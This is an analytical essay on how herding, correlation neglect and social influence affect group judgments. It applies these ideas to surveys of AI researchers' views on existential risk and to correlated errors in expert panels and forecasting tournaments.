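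Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the true figures were public. His test could therefore indicate irrationality where there was none. This makes the 2:1 threshold uncertain, but Huck and Oechssler's separate experiment also suggests that people rely heavily on their own signals.

They may have a motive for this outside the laboratory. *The Wisdom Of Others* points out that copying other people suggests a lack of confidence in one's own information and analysis. Researchers might feel this motive more strongly than most people, because their reputations depend partly on having views of their own.

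Stubbornness costs the stubborn person money, but it helps everyone behind her. Suppose each farmer goes by her own trial unless the odds against it exceed 2:1. Bob no longer tosses a coin, so his choice reveals his result. If Ann and Bob both plant and Carol's trial is bad, the odds against her trial are exactly 2:1, so she rejects the seed. A cascade now requires a lead of three farmers, and the probability that it is a wrong one is

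$$\frac{(1/3)^3}{(1/3)^3 + (2/3)^3} = \frac{1}{9}$$

or 11%, compared with 29% when everyone was rational. Carol is right 67% of the time, and would have been right 74% of the time if she had followed her neighbours whenever they agreed. But the likelihood ratio of the cascade rises from 2.5 to 8, so agreement among people who are slow to follow is much better evidence.

### Seeing other people's estimates

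People estimating a number can move part of the way toward the others' answers, whereas people guessing an urn can only follow the others or not. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times, and between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing. They sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each good estimate.

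When students saw other people's answers, their own converged strongly, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the sorted answers. A range built outward from the middle had to include about one more estimate on each side than in the control condition before it contained the truth. The students' confidence rose relative to the control condition.

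Something similar could happen to the three engineers who estimated 140, 155 and 170 degrees for a battery that catches fire at 150. If each moves four fifths of the way to their average, their estimates become 152, 155 and 158. The average is still 5 degrees too high, but a reader who sees only the revised estimates will probably conclude, wrongly, that the answer lies between 152 and 158.

The engineers' own estimates have improved, with their average squared error dropping from 175 to 31. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, average individual error must fall by as much as the spread. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, checked this relationship in 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. The spread fell in 90% of the trials, and individuals usually became more accurate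 even when the group's average got worse. Social influence can therefore make people in a field more accurate while making their agreement more misleading to outsiders.

The group's average can improve too. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked more than 1,300 people to estimate such things as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. They worked in groups of forty and gave three answers to each question. In the decentralised networks, everyone saw the average answer of four other people. A control group revised their answers alone. The results, in standard deviations of the first estimates, were:

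| | Decentralised networks | People working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | 0.96 to 0.55 | 0.97 to 0.95 |
| Error of the group's average | 0.70 to 0.62 | 0.69 to 0.68 |
| Average individual error | 0.99 to 0.76 | 1.00 to 0.97 |

The group's error fell by about 11%, and it fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups. Becker and colleagues found that people with worse first answers revised them more, even after allowing for their distance from their neighbours' average. Because the more accurate people changed their answers less, the others' answers moved towards theirs.

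Becker and colleagues also tested star networks, in which 39 people saw only the answer of one central person. If the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. If it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another, so choosing the central person more carefully could not have reduced the error much.

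Network structure explains why the star networks were so erratic, but it doesn't fully explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no clear improvement, because their students were all equally visible to one another. A formula from Pilgrim and Becker helps here. If people repeatedly average their own views with those of others, giving each person a fixed weight, then

$$\frac{\text{change in the group's average}}{\text{standard deviation of first estimates}} = c_v \times r$$

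where $c_v$ measures how unequal people's influence is, and $r$ is the correlation between a person's influence and her first estimate. If everyone has equal influence, $c_v$ is zero and the average can't move. But influence can be unequal even when everyone is equally visible, because some people are more stubborn. With a $c_v$ of 0.5 and an $r$ of −0.4, for example, the average falls by a fifth of a standard deviation. This is an improvement if the group's estimate was too high, as long as it doesn't overshoot, and makes matters worse if it was too low.

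The results of the two experiments may also differ less than their conclusions do. Lorenz and colleagues mention that group error fell slightly under social influence, and their 24 groups per condition may have been too few to detect an improvement of 11%. They also measured group error differently, using the geometric mean of the estimates because it is much less sensitive to large outliers. The true number of murders was 198, but a few enormous guesses raised the arithmetic mean of the first estimates to 838, while the geometric mean was 174.

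Concentrating influence in one person can help a group when some estimates are outliers. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When first estimates were roughly normally distributed, groups with evenly spread influence had lower errors. When the estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, groups with more concentrated influence did better. Suppose the truth is 150, nine people say 100 and one says 10,000, so the average is 1,090. If one randomly chosen person gets a third of the influence and the rest is divided equally among all ten, the group's estimate becomes 760 nine times in ten, which is closer to the truth, and 4,060 one time in ten. Almaatouq and colleagues compare how often each structure comes closer to the truth, and acknowledge that another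 measure of success could give a different answer. An outsider who can see all ten estimates can avoid this risk by taking the median, which is 100.

None of this helps if almost everyone finds the same wrong answer convincing. In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments in which people could revise their answers after social influence. Groups easily went wrong on questions that suggested one compelling wrong answer, even though people could have found the right one by logic. Participants who at first admitted they were unsure learned more than those who started out confidently wrong. If a central argument about AI risk, on either side, contains an error that most people miss, exchanging conclusions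 is unlikely to expose it.

### Counting the same report twice

In the experiments described so far, people started from separate judgments. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied what happens when reports overlap from the start. Correlation neglect means treating such reports as separate evidence.

In one version of the experiment, 96 participants estimated a hidden number from four reports. In one round the hidden number was −23, and four computers produced the signals 810, −822, −99 and 409, whose average is 74.5. Half of the participants saw these signals. The other half saw 810 and three reports that each averaged 810 with one of the other signals (−6, 355.5 and 609.5). They could recover each of the other signals by doubling the report and subtracting 810. Someone who averaged the four reports would get about 442, because the first signal would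 count for five eighths of the total instead of a quarter. The median answer was 75 for those who saw the separate signals and 208.5 for those who saw the overlapping reports.

Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect on a scale where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is complete double counting. In their main experiment, with 47 people in each condition, the median was 0.68 for overlapping reports and 0.05 for separate ones. Tripling the payments left the median for overlapping reports almost unchanged at 0.65, and people did not improve over ten rounds. When they sorted participants statistically into two types, about 17% were close to rational and the other 83% had an average neglect of 0.79.

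The problem seems to be noticing the overlap, since most participants had the mathematical skills to correct for it. In a simpler version of the task, median neglect fell to zero. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also found that directing people's attention to the correlation and the underlying signals greatly reduced neglect. People who report on AI risk might therefore prevent much of the double counting by adding a sentence to explain that, for example, five statements rely on the same forecast.

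People may be better at spotting some kinds of dependence than others. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople failed to see that shared evidence makes reports redundant, but seemed more accurate about sources with shared backgrounds. A reader might therefore discount the agreement of two researchers who had the same teacher, but fail to notice when two strangers rely on the same paper. Pilditch and colleagues also found that people miss cases where dependence makes a report more informative, as when Bailey read Campbell's report on the plane crash and rejected it.

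One person can show both correlation neglect and the stubbornness seen in the cascade experiments, though the two may look like opposites. Suppose a reader hears several organisations repeat the result of one battery test with a likelihood ratio of 4. She gives each announcement half its proper weight, which reduces its ratio to $\sqrt{4}$, or 2, but she treats the announcements as independent. After two announcements her combined ratio is 4, which happens to be correct. After ten it is 1,024, although the correct ratio is still 4. Underweighting each announcement therefore limits her error when there are a few repetitions, but not when there are many.

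### Advice from several AI systems

People now face the same problem when they put one question to several AI systems. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that if twenty systems are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet a user would see all twenty agree on only about 12% of questions, and would see at least two systems on each side on 61%.

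If twenty such systems agreed much more often than that, it would probably be because many of the questions were easy or the systems shared errors. The user can't tell which from the answers alone. She may well find a unanimous panel more reassuring than a divided one, although the divided panel could be the one with independent members.

Sasahara and colleagues cite related experiments, though they didn't test how users react. In one, people conformed less to a panel of AI advisers when a single adviser dissented, and wider disagreement left people confused. In another, individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. It is reasonable to lose some confidence after a close vote. If fourteen independent systems are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

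### From the laboratory to AI risk

Correlation neglect seems the finding most likely to carry over to outsiders who read about AI risk. Enke and Zimmermann's participants had four reports and could have corrected for the overlap with simple arithmetic, but most failed to. A newspaper reader who sees a dozen warnings about AI, or a dozen dismissals, usually doesn't know the sources behind them. People in the field know more about who learned what from whom, so they could do better, but only if they think to use that knowledge.

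It is much less clear whether discussion makes the field's average estimate of AI risk more accurate. The improvement that Becker and colleagues found depended on accurate people changing their estimates less than others did. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a jar may have some sense of how good her guess is. A researcher might refuse to change her estimate of AI risk because she has good evidence, or because she has defended it in public for ten years. Since the right answer isn't known, nobody can check whether the people who hold firm are more accurate.

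Professionals also face different incentives from the students in these experiments. Lorenz and colleagues designed their payments so that students gained nothing by agreeing with one another. Enke and Zimmermann's higher stakes raised average earnings in the overlapping condition only from about €10 to €19. AI researchers have much more at stake, and their rewards don't depend only on accuracy. Disagreeing with colleagues can lose them a job, a grant or a friend, none of which the anonymous students risked, but it may also gain them attention. We therefore can't infer from the laboratory results whether professionals follow one another too little, as Weizsäcker's players did, or too much.

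The cascade experiments also gave every participant a private draw from the urn, which is why stubborn players helped those who came after them. Some AI researchers have comparable private evidence, such as unpublished results from tests of a model. Other researchers know only the arguments and papers their colleagues have also read, and their stubbornness helps those colleagues only if the stubborn researchers have examined the material for themselves.

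## What surveys of AI experts show about agreement on risk

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about risk, and their results are easy to quote in support of opposing views. In one survey, more than a third of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In another, only about 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their biggest worry about AI.

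The higher figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the group's 2023 survey of people who had recently published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists those results as still to come. The lower figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, who let researchers describe their worries in their own words.

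Severin Field led two smaller studies of why researchers disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested experts' knowledge of AI safety and asked for their opinions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed researchers about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed their invitees. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's views on catastrophe.

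| Survey | When | Who answered | Question about risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues, 15% of those invited | Chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, in several versions | Medians of 5% or 10%; 38% to 51% of people gave at least 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, 4% of those invited | The one thing that worries you most about AI | Existential risk 3.4%; alignment and control 4.0% |
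| Field | Published 2025 | 111 experts, about 10% of those invited | Agreement with nine statements | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers, 14% of those invited | Interviews about automating AI research | 20 put it among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| Summit survey | February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to publication | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median of 25% |
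| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | The panel's AI experts | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### What the questions measure

The 3% and the 38% to 51% are compatible, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst outcome she considers possible. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may worry more about misinformation, which she can already see. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have felt this way. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86% said false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The two groups were also similarly optimistic. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 87% of the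 London respondents thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of answers and coding them by hand. The final list has separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, and disempowerment. Together these five account for up to 12% of answers, more than the most common single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. However, some of those answers have little to do with extinction, and four categories about how people use AI total nearly 25%. Existential risk is a minority worry under any reasonable grouping, but 3% is at the low end of what the answers support.

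In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, since a risk can be real and still exaggerated, but a journalist could report either figure alone as the experts' verdict.

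The definitions of catastrophe differ too. The Forecasting Research Institute's question covers a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves humanity in charge, but not a takeover in which nobody dies. The summit's question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so its 25% isn't purely an estimate of AI risk. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. AI Impacts' questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, and the organization warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary of the answers.

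Answers to questions about policy are even harder to compare. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said that faster progress would. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These results don't establish a trend, because the 2023 question had no option to stop and asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic rather than which they favoured. Opinion may well have shifted, though, in three years of rapid progress.

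### Who chose to answer

Most of the people whom these researchers contacted never replied. If worried people were more likely to reply, the surveys would exaggerate concern.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that this bias is small in its own survey. It wrote to about 20,000 authors individually, offered payment, and described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance at a question about extinction. AI safety researchers probably responded more often than others, but only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

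Suppose that only 20% of the authors whom AI Impacts contacted would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but response bias raised the share to 38% in the results. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 28% of the worried authors must then have replied, but only 12% of the others, making worried authors about two and a half times as likely to reply. The largest demographic difference that AI Impacts mentions is that men were roughly one and a half times as likely to reply as women. A factor of two and a half seems too much for an invitation that didn't mention risk, though a smaller bias is quite possible.

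AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of such machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the result. But it also makes the result less informative about AI, because people who had at most discussed the subject a few times can't have reached 5% by studying it. They may have taken it from news coverage, or they may write 5% for anything that seems unlikely but possible. The survey would then accurately measure an impression that researchers share with many other people, and thousands of answers based on that impression would be little more evidence about AI risk than one.

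AI Impacts says that the survey numbers are probably not a reliable forecast, but that they show the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk is false. They do show this, and would even if the response bias were fairly large.

The London survey is more exposed to this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the responses the team analysed, and adds that the team doesn't appear to report any effort to measure response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and note that the organisation focuses on existential risk. They themselves describe existential risks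 as speculative and want policymakers to concentrate on other harms. Each team found roughly what its critics would have expected, which is a reason to look closely at the wording each chose.

The summit's organisers invited people who were prominent in work on existential risk, and few people take up such work if they think the risk is negligible. None of the 59 respondents gave a probability below 5%, and answers ranged up to 95%, so the group agreed that the risk was serious but not on its size. A critic pointed out that the event's reading list included memos by some of the community's best-known members, which may have influenced the answers. The organisers thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

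### Wording as a shared source of error

A badly worded question affects everyone who answers it, so asking more people doesn't help. With 2,778 respondents, chance would move a figure like 38% by only about two percentage points either way, but the four versions of AI Impacts' question produced figures from 38% to 51%.

Some of that spread is reasonable, because the versions asked about slightly different things. But it is odd that the median was 5% among respondents who estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% among those who estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so a real difference between the two groups is unlikely.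 Mentioning a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The gap between the medians is modest, but the same pattern appeared in 2022.

Questions about timing show much larger effects. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. These answers seem inconsistent, since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The form of the answer also mattered. People who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put human-level machines about 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put them about 34 years away.

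A test by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that probabilities of extinction may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Researchers gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to estimate the risk of extinction as "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the ones people gave when asked in the usual way. A reduction of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

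AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why she would write 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, which are even harder to explain this way. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has replicated the effect. And if careful thought about rare events usually led people to tiny probabilities, those who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower numbers than others, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

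These replies make it unlikely that respondents had a tiny number in mind and misreported it, but many may still have had no definite number in mind and been influenced by the question. A percentage box suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100, and an example about lightning suggests very small ones, so neither format is neutral. It would be a mistake to adopt the lower figure just because respondents had examples to think about, or to treat 5% as a measurement when another reasonable way of asking might have produced a very different number.

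Comparisons that keep the wording fixed are safer, because an error that affects both figures equally will largely cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Even if both percentages are much too high, the experts clearly believe that speed matters. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year. Its median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Over the same period, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers as a group came to expect advanced AI much sooner without becoming more worried about it, which is surprising if they think the danger comes from having too little time to prepare.

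### Knowledge or selection?

People who work on AI safety are more worried than other AI researchers. The summit's median was 25%, compared with 5% or 10% among AI Impacts' respondents, although the questions differed. Field asked all respondents to rate the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.3, industry staff 3.6 and safety researchers 1.6.

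Safety researchers might be more worried because they know more about the danger. Field favours this explanation and suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. He tested experts' familiarity with concepts including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and another 63% had at most heard of it. (His abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it, which was a separate answer indicating less familiarity.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

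We would expect this pattern if learning about AI safety makes people worried, but also if worried people are more likely to learn about AI safety. Suppose that 1,000 researchers hear the basic argument for AI risk, and 200 of them find it convincing. Half of those 200 go on to read the specialist literature, as do a tenth of the other 800, and the reading changes nobody's opinion. The literature then has 180 readers, of whom 100, or 56%, are worried. Among the 820 others, 100, or 12%, are worried. A survey would therefore find that people who know the terms used in the literature are far more worried than those who don't.

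Suppose instead that 180 researchers picked at random had read the literature, and that it had persuaded many of them, so that 56% ended up worried compared with 12% of the rest. The survey results would be identical, but 56% would be the best guide to what informed people conclude. In the first case, the relevant figure is the 20% of all researchers who found the argument convincing, because most of the specialists already agreed with it.

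People who know a field's vocabulary are often more likely to accept its claims, whether or not the claims are true. People who can define "herd immunity" are probably more worried than average about falling vaccination rates, and people who can explain "Mercury in retrograde" are probably more likely to believe in astrology. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 21% knew the term for the argument behind this claim.

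The safety researchers in Field's data were somewhat less familiar than the others with technical machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could therefore reverse his explanation and argue that worry comes from not knowing enough about how AI works. This argument has the same weakness as the one about instrumental convergence, and less data to support it. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study, and their average scores on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Fellows of one programme may share teachers and reading lists, so the number of independent opinions is probably lower than seven.

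Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Differences in familiarity could account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief, so ignorance of the term is at most a small part of why experts disagree.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing who learns about AI safety. Field included a brief one. He randomly gave participants one of three passages about the dangers of technology, or an ordinary magazine article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the view that people are sceptical only because nobody has shown them the arguments, since only 87 participants were left at this stage, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading is very different from years of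 study.

In AI Impacts' results, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar probabilities to those who had hardly considered it, or somewhat higher ones. If learning about the subject made people much more worried, the difference should be clearer. The large difference is between researchers in general and those who have made safety their career, the group in which selection ought to be strongest. It could still be that only professional work on safety provides the knowledge that matters.

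### Laboratories and universities

The same problem arises with researchers at AI companies, who see the newest systems first. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies, nine academics, and five people from elsewhere. The current employees mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that can automate AI research. The academics more often saw major obstacles, and were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive progress.

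Some interviewees thought that company researchers had better evidence. A former employee said that insiders had repeatedly watched AI overcome limits that outsiders had called fundamental. Others pointed to cultural differences. Company staff said that their leaders encouraged discussion of such scenarios, while a doctoral student said that academics who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". According to one professor, academics assume that anyone who doesn't criticise something doesn't know enough about it. Interviewees also suggested that companies have to impress investors, and that strong believers in advanced AI tend to leave universities for companies.

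All of these except the better evidence could make people agree whether or not they were right. The academic sceptics are also subject to shared influences, because they work under a review system that rewards criticism and remember decades in which AI fell short of what was promised.

The former employees had mixed views, although they had the same inside experience as the current ones. If experience alone explained the confidence of company researchers, those who had left should have shared it. Their mixed views fit an explanation based on incentives or selection, since they no longer had the same employer to please. But there were only four of them, and people who leave a company may have left because they disagreed with it.

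Interviewees generally said that their colleagues thought much as they did. If so, interviewing another seven people at the same companies would have added little, and the 25 interviews are closer to a sample of a handful of workplaces than to 25 independent opinions. Twenty of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks, but this doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers would, because Field and colleagues found some interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal networks. However, they also asked interviewees to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have made the sample more varied.

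The divide may also be narrower than it appears. Karanam reports that about the same share of people in academia and industry named existential risk as their greatest worry. Her industry group covers far more than the leading AI companies, but the finding suggests that people can disagree about how soon AI will automate research without disagreeing about what to fear.

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In an earlier version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking 671 respondents how much their views on when human-level machines would arrive differed from those of the typical AI researcher. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although the forecasts were spread over many decades. People who mostly talk to like-minded colleagues could easily misjudge how much the field disagrees, and might then describe their department's consensus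 as the field's.

### Following the same people

A one-time survey can't show whether people changed their minds or different people joined the field. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can help because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.

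Selection into AI research can't explain why the same people raised their estimates. They may have learned from nine months of progress in AI, or they may have followed a change in the opinions around them. Both groups were reading much the same news, so their convergence doesn't count as two independent confirmations. Also, the question was about the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad.

AI experts and superforecasters hold similar views on smaller disasters. In the panel's next round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Most superforecasters didn't build their reputations in AI, so their answer is hard to attribute to the kind of person who chooses to work on it. The two groups differ more on extinction. In a 2022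 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Selection into the field is one possible reason for that gap.

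## Measured correlation in errors: expert panels, AI forecasts and language models

Surveys record what experts believe about AI risk, but not whether their errors are correlated. Measuring that correlation requires comparing experts' answers with the truth, so the questions have to be about something other than extinction. Risk analysts have collected such questions for decades. More recently, forecasters have begun to score predictions about AI, and researchers can compare language models' errors on thousands of questions at a time.

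### Panels of experts

Delft University of Technology keeps a database of expert panels on subjects ranging from nuclear safety to office rents. Each expert gives a best estimate and an uncertainty range for the quantities the panel is studying. The experts also answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used the seed questions to measure error correlation. They gave an expert a score of +1 if her best estimate was above the true value and −1 if it wasn't, and calculated the correlation between each pair of experts' scores. In a panel of eight on how radioactive material disperses, the average correlation was 0.55. On ten of the 23 seed questions, all eight experts erred on the same side (eight times too low and twice too high). If their errors had been independent,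 we would expect this on fewer than one question. Among five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities, the average correlation was 0.32.

The formula for the effective number of experts gives about 1.6 independent experts for the panel of eight and about 2.2 for the five investment managers. The true figures may be lower, because the scores leave out the size of each error. If errors are jointly normal with mean zero, a correlation of 0.55 between their signs implies a correlation of 0.76 between the errors themselves, which lowers the figure for the panel of eight to 1.3.

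Kallen and Cooke rejected independence at the 5% level in about half of their panels, and thought this might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the result depended heavily on how many seed questions a panel had answered. The test detected dependence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 questions, and in only one of the 14 with fewer. Most of the panels where it found no dependence probably had too little data to reveal a correlation.

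Correlation can also mislead. If every expert were too low on every question, they would all be making the same mistake, but nobody could calculate a correlation because their scores would never vary. When the true value is surprising, almost everyone errs in the same direction even if they reasoned separately, so a high correlation doesn't prove that shared training or sources caused it.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, later analysed 40 of the larger panels, with 698 experts. He remarks that scientists on such panels have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other, as many people who work on AI risk do. This time he recorded where the true value fell within each expert's probability distribution, and found a mean correlation between experts of 0.39. At that correlation, the average panel of about 17 members is equivalent to 2.3 independent experts. Errors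 were much more correlated in the experts' best estimates than in their 90% ranges.

Cooke also found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges tended to succeed or fail along with their colleagues' were more accurate than other experts in panels that judged uncertainty well, but less accurate in panels that judged it badly. Someone who doesn't know how well a panel judges uncertainty therefore can't use agreement as a sign of quality.

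It is less clear how to correct for these correlations. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study then in the database and found that models that allowed for correlation gave better forecasts when experts' judgments were correlated. Kallen and Cooke had tried a method that assumes the same correlation between every pair of experts, but it was worse calibrated than equal weighting in both of the panels described above. Hartley and French (2021) instead sort correlated experts into clusters, which seems more realistic for a field with several schools of thought.

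### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four stages, they made, debated and revised forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives to be persuasive as well as accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

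Months of debate did little to close the gap between the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, which was 3%, and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Individual estimates differed far more than the two medians did. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

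| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, so they erred in the same direction. They submitted their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

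The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but how strongly this supports their view of AI progress depends on how the four questions are related. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view would be about 65. But all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so together they may be little more evidence than a single outcome, with a ratio between 2 and 4.

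The climate results are another reason for caution, because the AI experts' more accurate forecasts may partly reflect enthusiasm for their subject. In both fields, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger.

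The institute picked these questions because the results were surprising, so they overstate how often both groups were wrong together. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple forecast that nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so a good part of the error was specific to each person and cancelled out. Accuracy had no detectable relationship with people's views about long-term risk.

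More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

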